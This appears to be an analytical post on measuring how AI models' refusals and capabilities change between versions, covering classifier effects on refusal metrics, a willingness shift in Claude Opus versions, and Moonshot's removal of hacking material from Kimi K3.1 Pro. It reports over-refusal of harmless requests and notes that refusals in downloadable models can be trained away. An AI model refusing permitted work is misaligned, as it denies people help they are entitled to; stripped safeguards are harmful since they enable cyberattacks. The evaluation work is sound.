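Jordan's results for JailbreakBench, which cover 97 harmful and 100 harmless requests, let us calculate how the classifier affects d′ and c. All three rows below describe the same replies from Opus 5.

| What counts as a refusal | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
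|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and the model's own refusals | 89.7% | 8.0% | 2.67 | 0.07 |
| The model's own refusals, as a share of all requests | 71.1% | 4.0% | 2.31 | 0.60 |
| The model's own refusals, as a share of requests not blocked | 87.3% | 4.2% | 2.87 | 0.29 |

The criterion ranges from 0.07 to 0.60 for the same model and requests, depending on the counting method. A developer could make a new version look much more or much less cautious just by changing that method.

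The last row best describes the model, but it leaves out the 18 harmful requests that the classifier blocked. Opus 5 might have refused all of them or none, and finding out would require testing the same weights without the classifier. The share of harmful requests refused in that test could be anywhere from 71.1% to 89.7%.

This matters for comparisons because developers change filters along with models. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access. A security engineer who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would see fewer refusals in this work even if the two models were equally cautious. A filter update can also increase refusals, which may be why refusals of harmless protein-design tasks more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

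### A change in willingness between versions of Claude Opus

Jordan's main experiment happens to include three versions of Claude Opus. Each of 60 requests asked for an unflattering opinion, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its known problems, and told the model to name just one. Ability hardly matters on this task, because any of these models can name an agency.

Jordan sent each request ten times in each of three situations: at the start of a conversation, after a neutral factual question about the same industry, and after a more extreme version of the request. The extreme version asked the model to rank every agency and to claim that anyone who disagreed was a fool.

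| Share of requests answered | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 6.5% | 3.7% | 29.3% |
| After a neutral question | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| After a more extreme request | 32.3% | 17.3% | 65.8% |

Opus 5 was more willing to answer than Opus 4.8 in every situation. The result is more convincing because Jordan used only requests that Opus 5 had declined at least once in four trial runs, which should have made Opus 5 look more reluctant than the other models.

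The size of the change, however, depended heavily on what came earlier in the conversation. It was 25.6 points when the request came first, 10.8 after a neutral question and 48.5 after the extreme request. The last figure is partly inflated because Opus 5 often went along with some of the extreme request, and after a clean refusal it answered only 42.3% of the time. Even so, the differences are large enough that a single refusal rate would describe this update poorly.

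When the model declined, it was nearly always because it would only be guessing, so Opus 5 was not necessarily more willing to help with anything harmful. The experiment included no matching requests for opinions that the evidence would support, so it can't show whether Opus 5 became better or worse at judging when an opinion is justified.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a safety measure that reduces what a model can do. It planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test.

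| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

In the test that Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model received the source code and compiled program of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint. It had three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Moonshot had found that hacking skill came from security content in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

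The middle row makes this comparison much more informative than an ordinary one between old and new models. Further training raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal then lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. If Moonshot had published only the scores of the two released models, readers could not have known that the removal had any effect.

Allowing three attempts makes the effect look a little smaller. If the attempts were independent and all the tasks equally hard, the success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. Either way, the released model is much better at hacking than its predecessor.

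The case also weakens an argument from the GPT-4 dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that later updates should change behaviour much more than capability, because a model acquires its capabilities in the first, expensive stage of training, which developers never repeat. That was reasonable in 2023, but Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its Kimi site as K3 with much more training on top, and the added training nearly tripled the score for hacking. It is no longer safe to assume that an update has left capabilities unchanged just because it kept the same base model.

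The score sets only a lower limit on willingness. A model can't solve a task without attempting it, so the released model must have attempted at least 81% of these. But the tasks came from a test of skill, and the model might respond differently to someone who said he wanted to break into a hospital's network. These three numbers would be the same even if K3.1 Pro had become more or less willing than K3 to help such a person.

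Forkast reports that a preliminary assessment by British and American government evaluators in July 2026 found that the safeguards of K3, the predecessor, did not stop it from engaging in offensive cyber operations. Refusals are in any case a weak protection for a model with downloadable weights, because users can train them away, as Bowen and colleagues did with Llama 3. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals, although a determined user could train the model on hacking material.

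### What public reports usually leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer the GPT-4 study within days because Chen and colleagues had released their prompts and every reply. Most system cards give only totals, and the same totals can support different conclusions. Suppose an old version refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless requests and a new version refuses 10. If those 10 are among the original 20, the update fixed 10 refusals and caused none, which would happen by chance about once in 500. If the new version refuses 10 different requests, the update fixed 20 refusals and caused 10. A difference at least that large would happen by chance about one time in ten, and the developer would have 10 new refusals to investigate.

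Results for each request would also let outsiders leave out a faulty category, compare only the questions that both versions could answer, or recalculate d′ for one topic at a time. Such results for Claude Mythos Preview would let them check whether its refusals of benign questions about drugs had also declined.

Reports seldom include a model's scores on harmless counterparts of the harmful requests. For Mythos Preview, scores on legitimate pharmacology questions would help to show whether it had become more willing to give dangerous answers about drugs or just knew more. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the scores of both training runs on ordinary programming would show whether removing the hacking material had reduced hacking skill in particular or coding skill in general.

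It also helps to know how much one version's answers vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues put the opinion questions to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, so most of that difference was not run-to-run variation.

Some of these gaps can't be filled later. Only one of the nine models in Jordan's study had a name tied to a fixed version, and the developers could change the other eight at any time. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. Once a developer withdraws the old version, outside testers can no longer test it with the harder requests, the harmless twins or the new version's system prompt.
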